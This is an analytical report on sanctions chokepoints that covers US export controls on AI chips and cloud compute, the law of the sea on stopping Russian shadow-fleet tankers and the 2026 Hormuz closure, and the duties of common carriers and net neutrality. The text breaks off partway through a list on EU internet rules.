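# Chokepoints that cannot legally be closed, and what they teach about controlling AI chips and cloud computing

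## What a chokepoint can do and how AI chip controls work

Sanctions and export controls restrict trade with a country, a company or a person, and governments enforce most of them at chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place, firm or service that most traffic of some kind must use, so whoever controls it can stop or observe that traffic. The Danish straits are a chokepoint for Russian oil leaving the Baltic. SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, is another, and so are the few factories that can make advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

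At some chokepoints, the law forbids stopping the traffic. A coastal state must generally let a foreign tanker cross its waters under the right of innocent passage, even if the oil on board is under sanctions. Anyone judging a control therefore has to ask whether it will work when some points on the route must stay open. The steps are to list the points the traffic must pass, establish what the law permits at each, find out how traffic escapes, estimate how much gets through, and choose among the checks that remain. The legal question comes early because smugglers plan around the law. They may choose a roundabout route because of who is allowed to open the container at each stop.

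### Denying passage and observing traffic

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains where chokepoints come from and what a state can do with one. Firms build networks for efficiency, and newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so traffic comes to run through a few hubs. Most of those hubs are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States. A state with authority over a hub can deny an adversary the use of it, and can also collect information from whatever passes through. Farrell and Newman call the first the chokepoint effect and the second the panopticon effect.

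SWIFT has been used both for surveillance and to deny access. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records, and SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the data, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia, complied. For years the Treasury secretly read payment messages to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, forbade SWIFT to serve sanctioned Iranian banks, and getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks. In 1997 the European Commission had treated SWIFT as something close to a public utility, with a duty of open access, but that duty did not protect the Iranian banks once the EU had legislated.

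The two uses conflict. A bank that SWIFT has expelled sends no more messages for the Treasury to read, and it has a strong reason to look for another channel. Farrell and Newman give the older example of Germany, which developed wireless in response to Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War. They also caution that markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity without shared infrastructure are unlikely to produce hubs of this kind. That description fits oil better than it fits advanced chips.

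### Why a point stays open

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it act. Their cases, together with the law of the sea, suggest three reasons why a chokepoint stays open.

One limit on using a chokepoint is legal. The right of innocent passage restrains states, while common carriage and net neutrality rules require private firms to carry all customers' goods or data without discrimination. A lawful government order usually overrides these duties on firms. The law can bar observation as well as denial of access. European privacy rules, for example, limit the data that commercial internet providers may collect, which leaves European governments with less to observe.

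A government may also lack jurisdiction over a chokepoint. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, and Farrell and Newman doubt that the United States could easily have closed it to Iran in 2012 if Europe had been united in opposition. But jurisdiction depends partly on leverage. In 2018 the United States threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT cut off Iranian institutions again despite the EU's objections.

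The last reason is that closing a chokepoint can harm the interests of the country that controls it. The United States had authority over many of the internet's main hubs and used them for surveillance, but it mostly held back from cutting other countries off. Successive administrations thought that an open internet spread democracy and made money for American firms. They had also committed themselves to keeping online commerce free of government control, and so had few legal tools for ordering a cutoff. Real cases will often combine these two reasons for restraint, national interest and a weak legal basis.

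The right remedy depends on why a chokepoint stays open. If the law forbids closing it, enforcement has to move to another point on the route. If a government lacks jurisdiction, it needs an ally's help or a rule that attaches to the goods themselves. If it has decided that closing the point is not worth the consequences, it can reverse that decision within a week. AI chips have no right of passage comparable to a ship's, and chipmakers have no general duty to serve every customer. So when chips get through, it is because a government lacks jurisdiction, has decided that closing the point is not worth the consequences, or did not notice them.

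### The route of an AI chip

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the chips at issue but do not manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the processor, and a packaging firm joins it to memory. Server makers build the chips into servers, distributors and freight forwarders move the servers, and a data centre installs them. The final user may rent the computing power remotely without ever possessing a chip.

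The designer can decline an order, but it often sells to a server maker rather than to the final user. The foundry can decline to make the chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes the rule that gives foundries a reason to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, the foundry or packager must overcome that presumption, and how it can do so depends on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. This check works against a Chinese firm that wants its own design made abroad, but not against someone reselling a finished Nvidia server.

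Checking for resale falls to the many firms in the middle of the chain, each of which sees only part of the transaction. A server maker or distributor knows the order and the delivery address, a forwarder knows the route, and a bank knows who paid. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the signs they should look for: a buyer with no history in the business, a forwarder listed in place of the end user, or payment from a company not named in the shipping documents. Government officers can also detain cargo at a port, and BIS carries out end-use checks to find out whether the goods are with the declared user.

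A data centre is harder to fake than an invoice because it needs power, cooling and floor space, and a supplier can check whether a supposed customer has them. The operator can log who used the chips, when and from where, and a cloud provider can refuse or close an account. Ownership of computing power is also fairly concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A customer they turn away can still try the owners of the other 29 percent.

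The AI chip supply chain is narrow at the foundry, widens among resellers and freight forwarders, and narrows again at the large cloud companies, though not as much as at the foundry. A government has the most firms to watch among the resellers and forwarders, and gets the least help from any one of them.

### What US export law covers

American chip controls apply to items more than to places. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything inside the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made goods. Other parts of the regulations determine whether the seller of a covered item needs permission.

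If a company ships an AI server from California to Singapore, that is an export, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the buyer sends the server on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another under BIS's *§ 734.14*. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to a firm across town, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Each of these steps may need a licence from the US government, depending on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

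BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open.

The Entity List names persons and addresses that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Nobody may export, reexport or transfer the items specified in a party's entry to that party without a licence. The list's weakness is that it does not name newly registered companies.

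Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can bring them under US export controls. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), a foreign-made item is controlled if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Advanced foundries depend on equipment built with American technology, so a chip can come under US law without entering the United States. The advanced computing version of the rule applies to all destinations, as Morrison Foerster note. For some firms on the Entity List, BIS also requires a licence for certain foreign-made products whenever the firm is a party to the deal.

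All this gives the United States a claim over the chip in Malaysia, but American officers still need the Malaysian government's consent to enter a warehouse there. Without it, the United States can only impose penalties from a distance, such as adding the reseller to the Entity List.

### Measuring compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: in essence, its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

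989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A BIS rule of November 2026 on computing power rented abroad has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, the TPP of one H100). Both units leave out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but moves data to and from memory at 4.8 terabytes per second rather than 3.35, which makes it better for many AI tasks.

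### US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction.

- **October 2022:** BIS imposed controls on certain advanced chips, on transactions for supercomputers and on chipmaking equipment, with China as the main target.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrote the limits around TPP, which caught chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. Corrections followed in April 2024, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).
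- **October 2024:** BIS let data centres in specified countries qualify in advance for shipments under a general authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.
- **December 2024:** BIS created further foreign direct product rules for chipmaking and, as its abstract of the rule records, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips.
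- **January 2025:** BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. In May, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts.
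- **January 2026:** BIS moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The January 2026 policy is the clearest case of a government reopening a chokepoint it could legally have kept closed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States.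 The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the application must list any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, eight places, including China and Russia.

According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the lenient review applies only to chips exported from the United States after an independent laboratory there has tested them. Reexports and shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a seller who wants the lenient review has to bring the chips to the United States first. The administration has in effect created a new chokepoint on American soil, where the laboratory can test a sample and the government can collect the 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed the day after BIS issued the rule.

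Laboratory inspection can confirm that a chip is the model named in the application, but not where the chip will be a year later. For remote use, BIS relies heavily on the Chinese buyer's own screening. The policy also varies by location, so a Chinese firm can seek case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

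Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, justified the policy change in the agency's press statement by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This implies that keeping the chokepoint closed would hold that ecosystem back. Beijing also influences which chips enter China. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), which reported the new policy, included a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200.

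## Establishing what a state may stop at sea

What a state may do to a passing ship depends mainly on where the ship is. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides the sea into zones, and a coastal state's authority over a ship weakens with each zone farther from land. The ship's nationality also matters, because the state that registers a ship, called its flag state, has primary legal authority over it. *Chasing the shadow fleet* (2026), a study from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that 171 states have ratified UNCLOS, including every state on the Baltic. The United States and Turkey have not, although the United States accepts much of the text as customary law, which can bind states that never joined the treaty.

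### The zones, from port to open ocean

A state has the most power over a foreign ship in port. Ports lie in internal waters, on the landward side of the baseline from which states measure the other zones. Foreign ships generally have no right of passage there, so the state can refuse entry, attach conditions to it, or inspect and detain the ship. The EU has closed its ports and canal locks to Russian-flagged ships, and Germany applies the ban to the Kiel Canal, the short cut between the Baltic and the North Sea. But a tanker taking Russian oil to Asia doesn't need an EU port. Shadow-fleet tankers carry sanctioned oil outside Western services, and many are old and have doubtful insurance. Beckman (2025) observes in *Environmental Risks to Coastal States from the Shadow Fleet* that these tankers avoid port inspections by anchoring offshore to take on food, fuel and spare parts.

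A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the baseline. But Articles 17 to 28, in the United Nations' *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, give foreign ships a right of innocent passage there. The ship must keep moving, and its passage must not be "prejudicial to the peace, good order or security of the coastal State". The state can make rules on traffic, pollution, customs and a few other matters, and it can confine tankers to particular lanes. It can take "the necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent. Under Article 25, it can also temporarily suspend innocent passage in a specified area if its security requires this, but the suspension must apply to all foreign ships alike.

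A coastal state is sovereign over its territorial sea, but its police powers on board a passing foreign ship are limited. Under Article 27, it should not make arrests or investigate a crime committed during the passage unless the consequences reach its territory, the crime disturbs the peace, the master or the flag state asks for help, or the case involves drug trafficking. If the crime took place before the ship entered the territorial sea, and the ship is only passing through from a foreign port, the state may do almost nothing on board about it. Article 28 puts similar limits on arresting a ship over a civil claim. In the contiguous zone, which extends up to 24 miles, the state can prevent or punish breaches of its customs and immigration laws, but only breaches within its territory or territorial sea.

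Many straits are so narrow that the territorial seas of the bordering states cover them completely. According to Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026), the 12-mile limit put some 138 additional straits under coastal jurisdiction. In exchange, the coastal states accepted a stronger right of passage, called transit passage, which is set out in Articles 37 to 44. It applies in straits that connect one stretch of high seas or exclusive economic zone with another, and the bordering states may neither hamper nor suspend it. Elsewhere in their territorial seas, these states can prevent passage that is not innocent, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that they have no such right over transit passage. Article 233 still lets them act against a merchant ship that breaks traffic-safety or pollution rules, but only if the violation causes or threatens major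 damage to the strait's marine environment, which an expired certificate alone would not do.

The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends beyond the territorial sea, out to 200 miles. The coastal state controls fishing, seabed resources and some environmental matters there, but the navigation rules are similar to those on the high seas. Article 58 preserves freedom of navigation, and Article 92 gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships.

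Pollution is the main exception. Article 220, in the United Nations' *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, gives a coastal state stronger powers in its EEZ as the harm becomes more serious. If the state has clear grounds to believe that a ship has broken international pollution rules in the zone, it can ask for the ship's identity and its last and next ports. It can inspect the ship if there has been a substantial discharge that causes or threatens significant pollution, and the ship refuses to answer or gives answers that plainly conflict with the facts. To detain the ship, it needs clear objective evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage. The threshold for inspection is lower in the territorial sea, where the state needs only clear grounds to believe that the ship broke pollution rules during its passage.

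Being a coastal state gives a country no authority over foreign ships on the high seas. Under Article 110, a warship can board a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it really has the same nationality as the warship. The same power applies in the EEZ. If the suspicion proves wrong and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation.

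The right to board a ship does not necessarily include the right to keep it. Beckman agrees that a stateless tanker has no passage rights, but asks what the warship should then do with it. In *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia*, a Kyiv School of Economics analysis, Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock argue that under customary law any state has jurisdiction over a ship without a flag. UNCLOS has no article on the point.

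### The Danish and Turkish straits

Under Article 35(c) of UNCLOS, transit passage does not displace the rules of a strait where a long-standing treaty already regulates passage. Denmark charged merchant ships a toll to use the straits between the Baltic and the North Sea until the Copenhagen Treaty of 1857 abolished it in exchange for a lump sum. When Denmark and Sweden ratified UNCLOS, they invoked Article 35(c) and declared that the 1857 regime still applied.

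Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock describe that regime as innocent passage that Denmark cannot suspend. Denmark can therefore stop a ship whose passage is not innocent, a power that Britain and France lack in the Strait of Dover. Voynikov and Dykhanov (2026), in *International legal aspects of the freedom of navigation and economic activities*, give the Russian reading, which limits Denmark more. They cite Article 1 of the 1857 treaty, under which no ship may be detained or delayed in the straits. Arguably, the article bars only detaining ships to collect tolls, since tolls were the treaty's subject. But the text favours the tanker, so Denmark would have to defend that narrower reading. Even then, it could stop the tanker only if the tanker had done something that made its passage non-innocent.

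The Montreux Convention of 1936 governs passage through the Turkish Straits, between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. Turkey's best-known power under it concerns warships. Just Security recounts that Turkey can regulate their passage in wartime and did so at the start of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Merchant ships have much stronger protection. In peacetime, Article 2 guarantees them freedom of transit under any flag and with any cargo, which clearly bars Turkey from stopping a tanker because it carries oil.

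### Whether sanctioned oil makes passage non-innocent

UNCLOS is less explicit about the ordinary territorial sea. Under Article 19, passage must not prejudice the coastal state's peace, good order or security, and the article lists twelve kinds of activity that do. The list includes weapons practice, spying, fishing, and wilful and serious pollution, but not carrying a particular cargo. The closest item is loading or unloading goods in breach of the coastal state's customs laws, and a passing tanker does neither. There is also a catch-all for activities with no direct bearing on passage, but carrying goods is the reason merchant ships make the passage.

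Article 24 is a larger obstacle because it forbids a coastal state from discriminating "against ships carrying cargoes to, from or on behalf of any State". A rule that stopped tankers because their oil was Russian would be hard to describe as anything but such discrimination.

Article 19 leaves unclear whether its list is complete. If a ship can fail the general test for reasons not on the list, a government could argue that oil revenue that funds a nearby war is prejudicial to its security. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1989 joint statement that the list is exhaustive, but their agreement does not bind other states. A government that treated the list as incomplete would still have to explain why Article 24 did not apply.

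Russia's legal position rests on this text and on the origin of the sanctions. Voynikov and Dykhanov, who work at Russian universities, stress that the UN Security Council has imposed no sanctions on Russia. The EU and the G7 countries imposed the price cap on Russian oil, and a foreign company that carries the oil to a third country does not break international law or, in most cases, the law of its own country. They argue that an EU listing closes EU ports and services to a tanker but creates no right to board it at sea.

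Most of this is sound. The less convincing argument is that EU sanctions law has no extraterritorial effect and so does not reach tankers in member states' territorial waters. Those waters are under the member states' sovereignty, and Article 24 protects a tanker there better than the limited reach of EU law does. Russia has also allowed less passage than its lawyers now ask of other states. Lott (2022), in *Hybrid Threats and the Law of the Sea*, treats the case of the commercial ship Vironia, in the Gulf of Finland, as a discriminatory denial of innocent passage, and examines the permit system that Russia applies there. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not change what Article 24 requires of Denmark or Estonia.

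### The arguments for stopping the tanker anyway

The Atlantic Council's *The US is taking action against Russia's shadow fleet* argues that European governments have been too timid and have turned UNCLOS into a "strategic straitjacket". It contends that the tankers' age, lack of insurance and evasive behaviour justify a broader reading of the powers to board and seize. The text of UNCLOS supports some of these grounds better than others.

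A spill from an ageing tanker in the shallow Baltic would be slow to clear, and the owner might be impossible to find. But Article 19 requires an act of "wilful and serious pollution", so the risk of a spill is not enough. Article 21 lets a coastal state set standards for the hulls and crews of passing ships only if they give effect to generally accepted international ones. PISM recommends strict checks of the certificates that international pollution conventions require, which would work well in a port. Article 25(2), which PISM suggests could justify restrictions on unsafe tankers, covers only ships on their way to the coastal state's own internal waters or port facilities, so it would not apply to a tanker bound for India.

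Missing insurance is a similarly weak ground for stopping a ship. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention requires tankers to carry cover for oil spills, and Beckman reports that most of the shadow fleet has none. The convention obliges its parties to enforce this on ships that enter or leave their ports, but it does not mention ships passing by. The EU now allows member states to inspect sanctioned ships in their waters that cannot prove they are insured, but Douglas and Nguyen, in *Baltic Backdrop*, find enforcement inconsistent. A coastal state can ask for proof of insurance by radio, but if it stops every ship that fails to answer, it risks breaching Article 24, which also forbids requirements that in practice deny innocent passage.

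A third argument appeals to security, and its strength depends on what the individual ship did. A tanker that launches a drone or collects intelligence in the territorial sea clearly loses its right of passage under Article 19. Damage to seabed cables is harder to bring under the article, which covers acts "aimed at" interfering with communications or other installations, so the state needs evidence of intent. Most cable damage also happens beyond the territorial sea. In December 2024 the anchor of the tanker Eagle S damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia in the Finnish EEZ. Finland seized the ship and prosecuted, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025. According to PISM, the court treated the event as a maritime incident under Article 97, which leaves prosecution to the flag state and the crew's home states.

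Suspending passage altogether would also fail. Estonia could close part of its territorial sea for its security, but the closure would have to be temporary and apply to every foreign ship, including those serving its own ports.

The Atlantic Council's argument about flags is stronger because it relies on an existing power and needs no broad reading of the law. Under Article 92, a ship may not change its flag during a voyage without a real change of ownership or registry, and a ship that uses two or more flags as convenient can be treated as stateless. A tanker owner can avoid this by registering properly, and Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock report that many owners have now done so in Russia.

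To get round the problem, these two analysts rely on Article 94, which requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships. If Russia knowingly registers unsafe tankers and does not supervise them, other states could call this a wrongful act and respond with countermeasures, withholding rights they normally owe to Russia, such as passage, until it complied. One advantage of the proposal is that states would not have to pretend that oil is a weapon. But the countermeasures would have to be proportionate and aimed at better supervision of ships, so states could not openly use them to enforce the price cap. They also would not address tankers flagged in other countries, such as Gabon.

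A Security Council resolution would be a much clearer legal basis for stopping ships. The Council authorised states to halt ships to enforce its sanctions on Iraq in 1990 and on the former Yugoslavia in 1992. But Russia can veto any such resolution against itself.

### A tanker's voyage from Primorsk to the Atlantic

A hypothetical tanker loads crude at Primorsk, a Russian port near St Petersburg, for delivery to India. It is on the EU sanctions list, flies the flag of Gabon and cannot show valid insurance. Large laden tankers take the Great Belt through Denmark because the Sound, between Denmark and Sweden, is too shallow for them.

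| Stage | Right of passage | What the coastal state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Primorsk and Russian waters | Russia decides | Russia could inspect the ship but has no wish to. No other state has authority. |
| Gulf of Finland | Freedom of navigation in an EEZ corridor | Estonia or Finland may track and radio the ship, board it on reasonable suspicion that it is stateless, and use the pollution powers of Article 220. |
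| Bornholmsgat, between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm | Freedom of navigation in an EEZ corridor | Sweden and Denmark have the same powers as Estonia and Finland. |
| Great Belt | Innocent passage that Denmark cannot suspend | Denmark may stop passage that is not innocent and inspect for a pollution breach. Russia disputes any power to detain. |
| Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden | Freedom of navigation in an EEZ corridor | Denmark and Sweden are back to flag checks and pollution powers. |
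| Strait of Dover | Transit passage | Britain and France may act on a safety or pollution breach that causes or threatens major damage. |
| Atlantic beyond 200 miles | Freedom of the high seas | Any state's warship may board on the grounds in Article 110. |

The corridors exist because the coastal states chose to create them. Douglas and Nguyen explain that Estonia and Finland agreed to claim less than the full 12 miles in the Gulf of Finland, which left a strip of EEZ down the middle. Denmark and Sweden made a similar agreement for the Kattegat in 1979. If Estonia and Finland had claimed their full territorial seas, the Gulf would probably have become a strait with transit passage, so they might not have gained much control over tankers.

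The EU listing gives no state the right to stop the ship on this voyage. On the better view of the law, the missing insurance doesn't either, although it gives Denmark a good reason to call the ship and watch it closely. The ship is more vulnerable because of its flag. If Gabon tells Estonia that the tanker is not on its register, the ship is stateless and has no flag state's protection anywhere between the Gulf of Finland and the Atlantic. If the owner moves it to the Russian register before it sails, statelessness is no longer a ground for stopping it, and any state that boarded it would be dealing with Russia directly.

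Denmark could also inspect a tanker that left a trail of oil in the Great Belt, and detain it if the evidence was sufficient. In the Kattegat corridor, the spill would have to be much more damaging before Denmark could detain the ship. A state that wants to use its pollution powers therefore does best to gather evidence and act while the tanker is still in the territorial sea.

### Estonia's attempts in 2025

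Estonia tested these limits twice in the spring of 2025, both times with a tanker bound for Russia, presumably to load. In April it detained the Kiwala. Douglas and Nguyen report that the ship was sailing without a flag, and they consider the detention lawful for that reason. Inspectors then recorded 40 defects, 29 of them substantial. The ship had technical faults and no safety management system, and the crew lacked papers showing that they had trained for emergencies. Voynikov and Dykhanov repeat these findings without disputing them, and concede that most of the tankers detained between 2024 and 2026 had departed from good practice in some way. They advise owners to keep their paperwork in order, which suggests they think the coastal states' real power lies in checking it.

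In the next attempt, in mid-May, the Estonian navy challenged the tanker Jaguar in the Gulf of Finland. A Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the Jaguar continued towards Primorsk under Estonian escort without being boarded. Douglas and Nguyen count the Jaguar as flagless too, so they judge this operation lawful. Voynikov and Dykhanov describe it as a Gabon-flagged ship in the EEZ, where carrying Russian oil is no ground for inspection, let alone detention. They acknowledge that Estonia may have meant to verify the flag under Article 110.

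So the dispute depends largely on the ship's registration status. Article 110 requires only reasonable suspicion for boarding, so Estonia did not need to be right about the flag. But it would have owed compensation if the suspicion had proved unfounded and the ship had done nothing to cause it. Douglas and Nguyen caution more generally that a coastal state is stretching the law if it interferes with a validly flagged tanker without the flag state's consent and outside the Article 110 grounds, even if the registry has no interest in supervising the ship. Russia's fighter jet showed a separate, non-legal limit, since its presence did not change Estonia's legal case.

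### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026, Iran used force to close the Strait of Hormuz, which lies between Iran and Oman and is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point. Before the war, the strait carried about a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that the strait was closed. *The Hormuz crisis*, a note by the law firm Penningtons, describes how Iran enforced the closure with warnings, mines and attacks on ships.

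Iran never joined UNCLOS and has persistently objected to transit passage, so it claims that only innocent passage applies, which would give it more control over traffic. *The Strait of Hormuz as a Key Theater of War* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, calls this argument weak. Even if it succeeded, it would not justify the closure, because under the older customary rule, as PISM states it, coastal states may not suspend innocent passage through international straits either. Fulcrum's *Passage Through Hormuz in a Time of War and Peace* warns that the law is more nuanced than many of Iran's critics allow, and a state at war has rights against enemy shipping that it lacks in peacetime. Those rights do not extend to firing on neutral merchant ships, and Just Security calls Iran's attacks on ships from Thailand, Japan and the Marshall Islands clearly unlawful.

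No court or police force exists to reopen a strait. In March the Security Council affirmed that impeding transit passage through the Strait of Hormuz was a serious threat to international peace, according to the US Army War College, but Russia and China vetoed another resolution on the crisis. A truce in June brought a partial reopening, which collapsed in July. In September some 80 countries demanded that Iran reopen the strait (MarineLink, *80 Countries Demand Hormuz Reopening at UN*, 2026). The United States has meanwhile run its own blockade of Iranian and Iran-linked ships since 13 April, apart from a pause of less than a month in the summer.

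The strait is still dangerous, and attacks increased in the autumn. A British maritime monitoring centre recorded 31 attacks in and around the strait in October, compared with 53 incidents in the previous seven months, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). By 2 December the year's total for the strait and the Persian Gulf had reached 150 attacks and 26 deaths, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Seeks UN Security Council Support to Address Rising Threats to Shipping* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) puts the pre-war average at about 138 ships a day, so about eight a day now cross with their tracking signals on.

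That count greatly understates the oil getting through, because many tankers switch their transponders off. On one Monday in August, ship-tracking data showed just two tankers in the strait, but the tracking firm Vortexa provisionally estimated that 5 million barrels of oil passed that day, according to MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026). ABC News reports that smaller tankers cross close to the Omani coast with their tracking off, then transfer their cargo to larger ships on the other side. The shadow fleet uses the same methods to evade Western sanctions, but in this case the United States helped to organise them. Iran has responded by blacklisting 45 tankers and attacking ships on the Omani route.

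## Establishing when carriers and networks may refuse traffic

The rules of passage at sea restrain governments, but private companies carry most goods and data, and some of them also have a legal duty to carry what customers bring them. A courier holding a box of AI servers in its warehouse overnight can, in practice, open an inquiry or send the box back. Whether a control works at that point depends on whether the courier is legally allowed to refuse the box and whether a government can make it refuse.

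### The common carrier's duty to serve

A common carrier is a business that carries people, goods or messages for the public and must serve anyone who asks on reasonable terms. The duty comes from English common law, which applied it to innkeepers, ferrymen and carters. A traveller often had only one inn or ferry available, so judges held that anyone who offered such a service to the public could not turn away a paying customer without good reason. American law extended the duty to railways and later to the telegraph and telephone. A US telephone company must charge just, reasonable and non-discriminatory rates and let other carriers connect to its network.

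The duty always had limits. A carrier could refuse a customer who would not pay, goods that were dangerous, illegal to carry or of a kind it did not handle, and any goods it had no room for. A private carrier, which chooses its customers and makes a separate contract with each, had no duty to serve the public. A firm that charters cargo planes to a few selected clients would normally count as a private carrier.

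A duty to accept all traffic does not free a carrier from responsibility for what it carries, and US export law rejects the argument that it does. Carriers have tended to make this argument, as SWIFT did when it refused to hand over its records in 1992.

### Net neutrality in the United States

Net neutrality imposes a similar duty on internet access providers, who may not block, slow or favour lawful traffic. Because the duty covers only lawful traffic, it already leaves room for sanctions.

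The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, has adopted and dropped net neutrality rules as the presidency passed between parties. In 2015 it classified broadband providers as common carriers and imposed the rules on them. It repealed the rules in 2018 and restored them in 2024. The legal dispute concerned two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which treats providers of a "telecommunications service" as common carriers but not providers of an "information service". A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. An information service lets users store, process or retrieve information.

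In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules in *In re MCP No. 185*. Another federal appeals court had upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, so the Sixth Circuit had to find the best reading for itself. It reasoned that broadband is an information service because a provider lets customers retrieve data stored on other companies' computers.

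The FCC objected that this would make the telephone an information service too, since callers also get information from the person at the other end. The court replied that the statute means stored data, whereas a telephone network only transmits speech as the speaker produces it. That answers the objection about telephones, but it is less convincing against the FCC's main point, that a provider passing on a film from Netflix is also only transmitting it.

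The decision changed little in practice because the 2024 rules, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, had never taken effect. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that the groups defending the rules would not appeal. The United States therefore has no federal net neutrality rules, but several states, including California, Washington, Oregon and Vermont, have their own, according to Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?*.

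California's law came under pressure in the autumn of 2026, when the federal government offered the state $1.42 billion to extend broadband on terms that would stop it enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) explained that the condition would protect the state's biggest providers, and urged California to challenge it in court before taking the money. She recalled that in 2018 Verizon slowed the connection firefighters were using to coordinate their response to what was then the largest wildfire in the state's history.

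California accepted the grant in early November but said it would stand by its net neutrality law, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state also wants to keep its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain telephone companies to offer basic service to anyone in their territory. The legal conflict is unresolved, but neither outcome would change Washington's sanctions powers, because California's law binds Verizon and its competitors and does not protect foreign websites from federal orders.

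### Europe's order to block Russian state media

The European Union's net neutrality rule is Article 3 of Regulation 2015/2120. It gives users a right to reach and distribute content whatever its origin or destination, in words that Britain has kept in its own law as *Safeguarding of open internet access*. Article 3(3) requires providers to treat all traffic equally. They may block or slow particular content only for as long as necessary, and only for one of three purposes:

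- to comply with EU legislation, or with national law that is consistent with it, including orders from courts and public authorities
- to protect the security and integrity of the network
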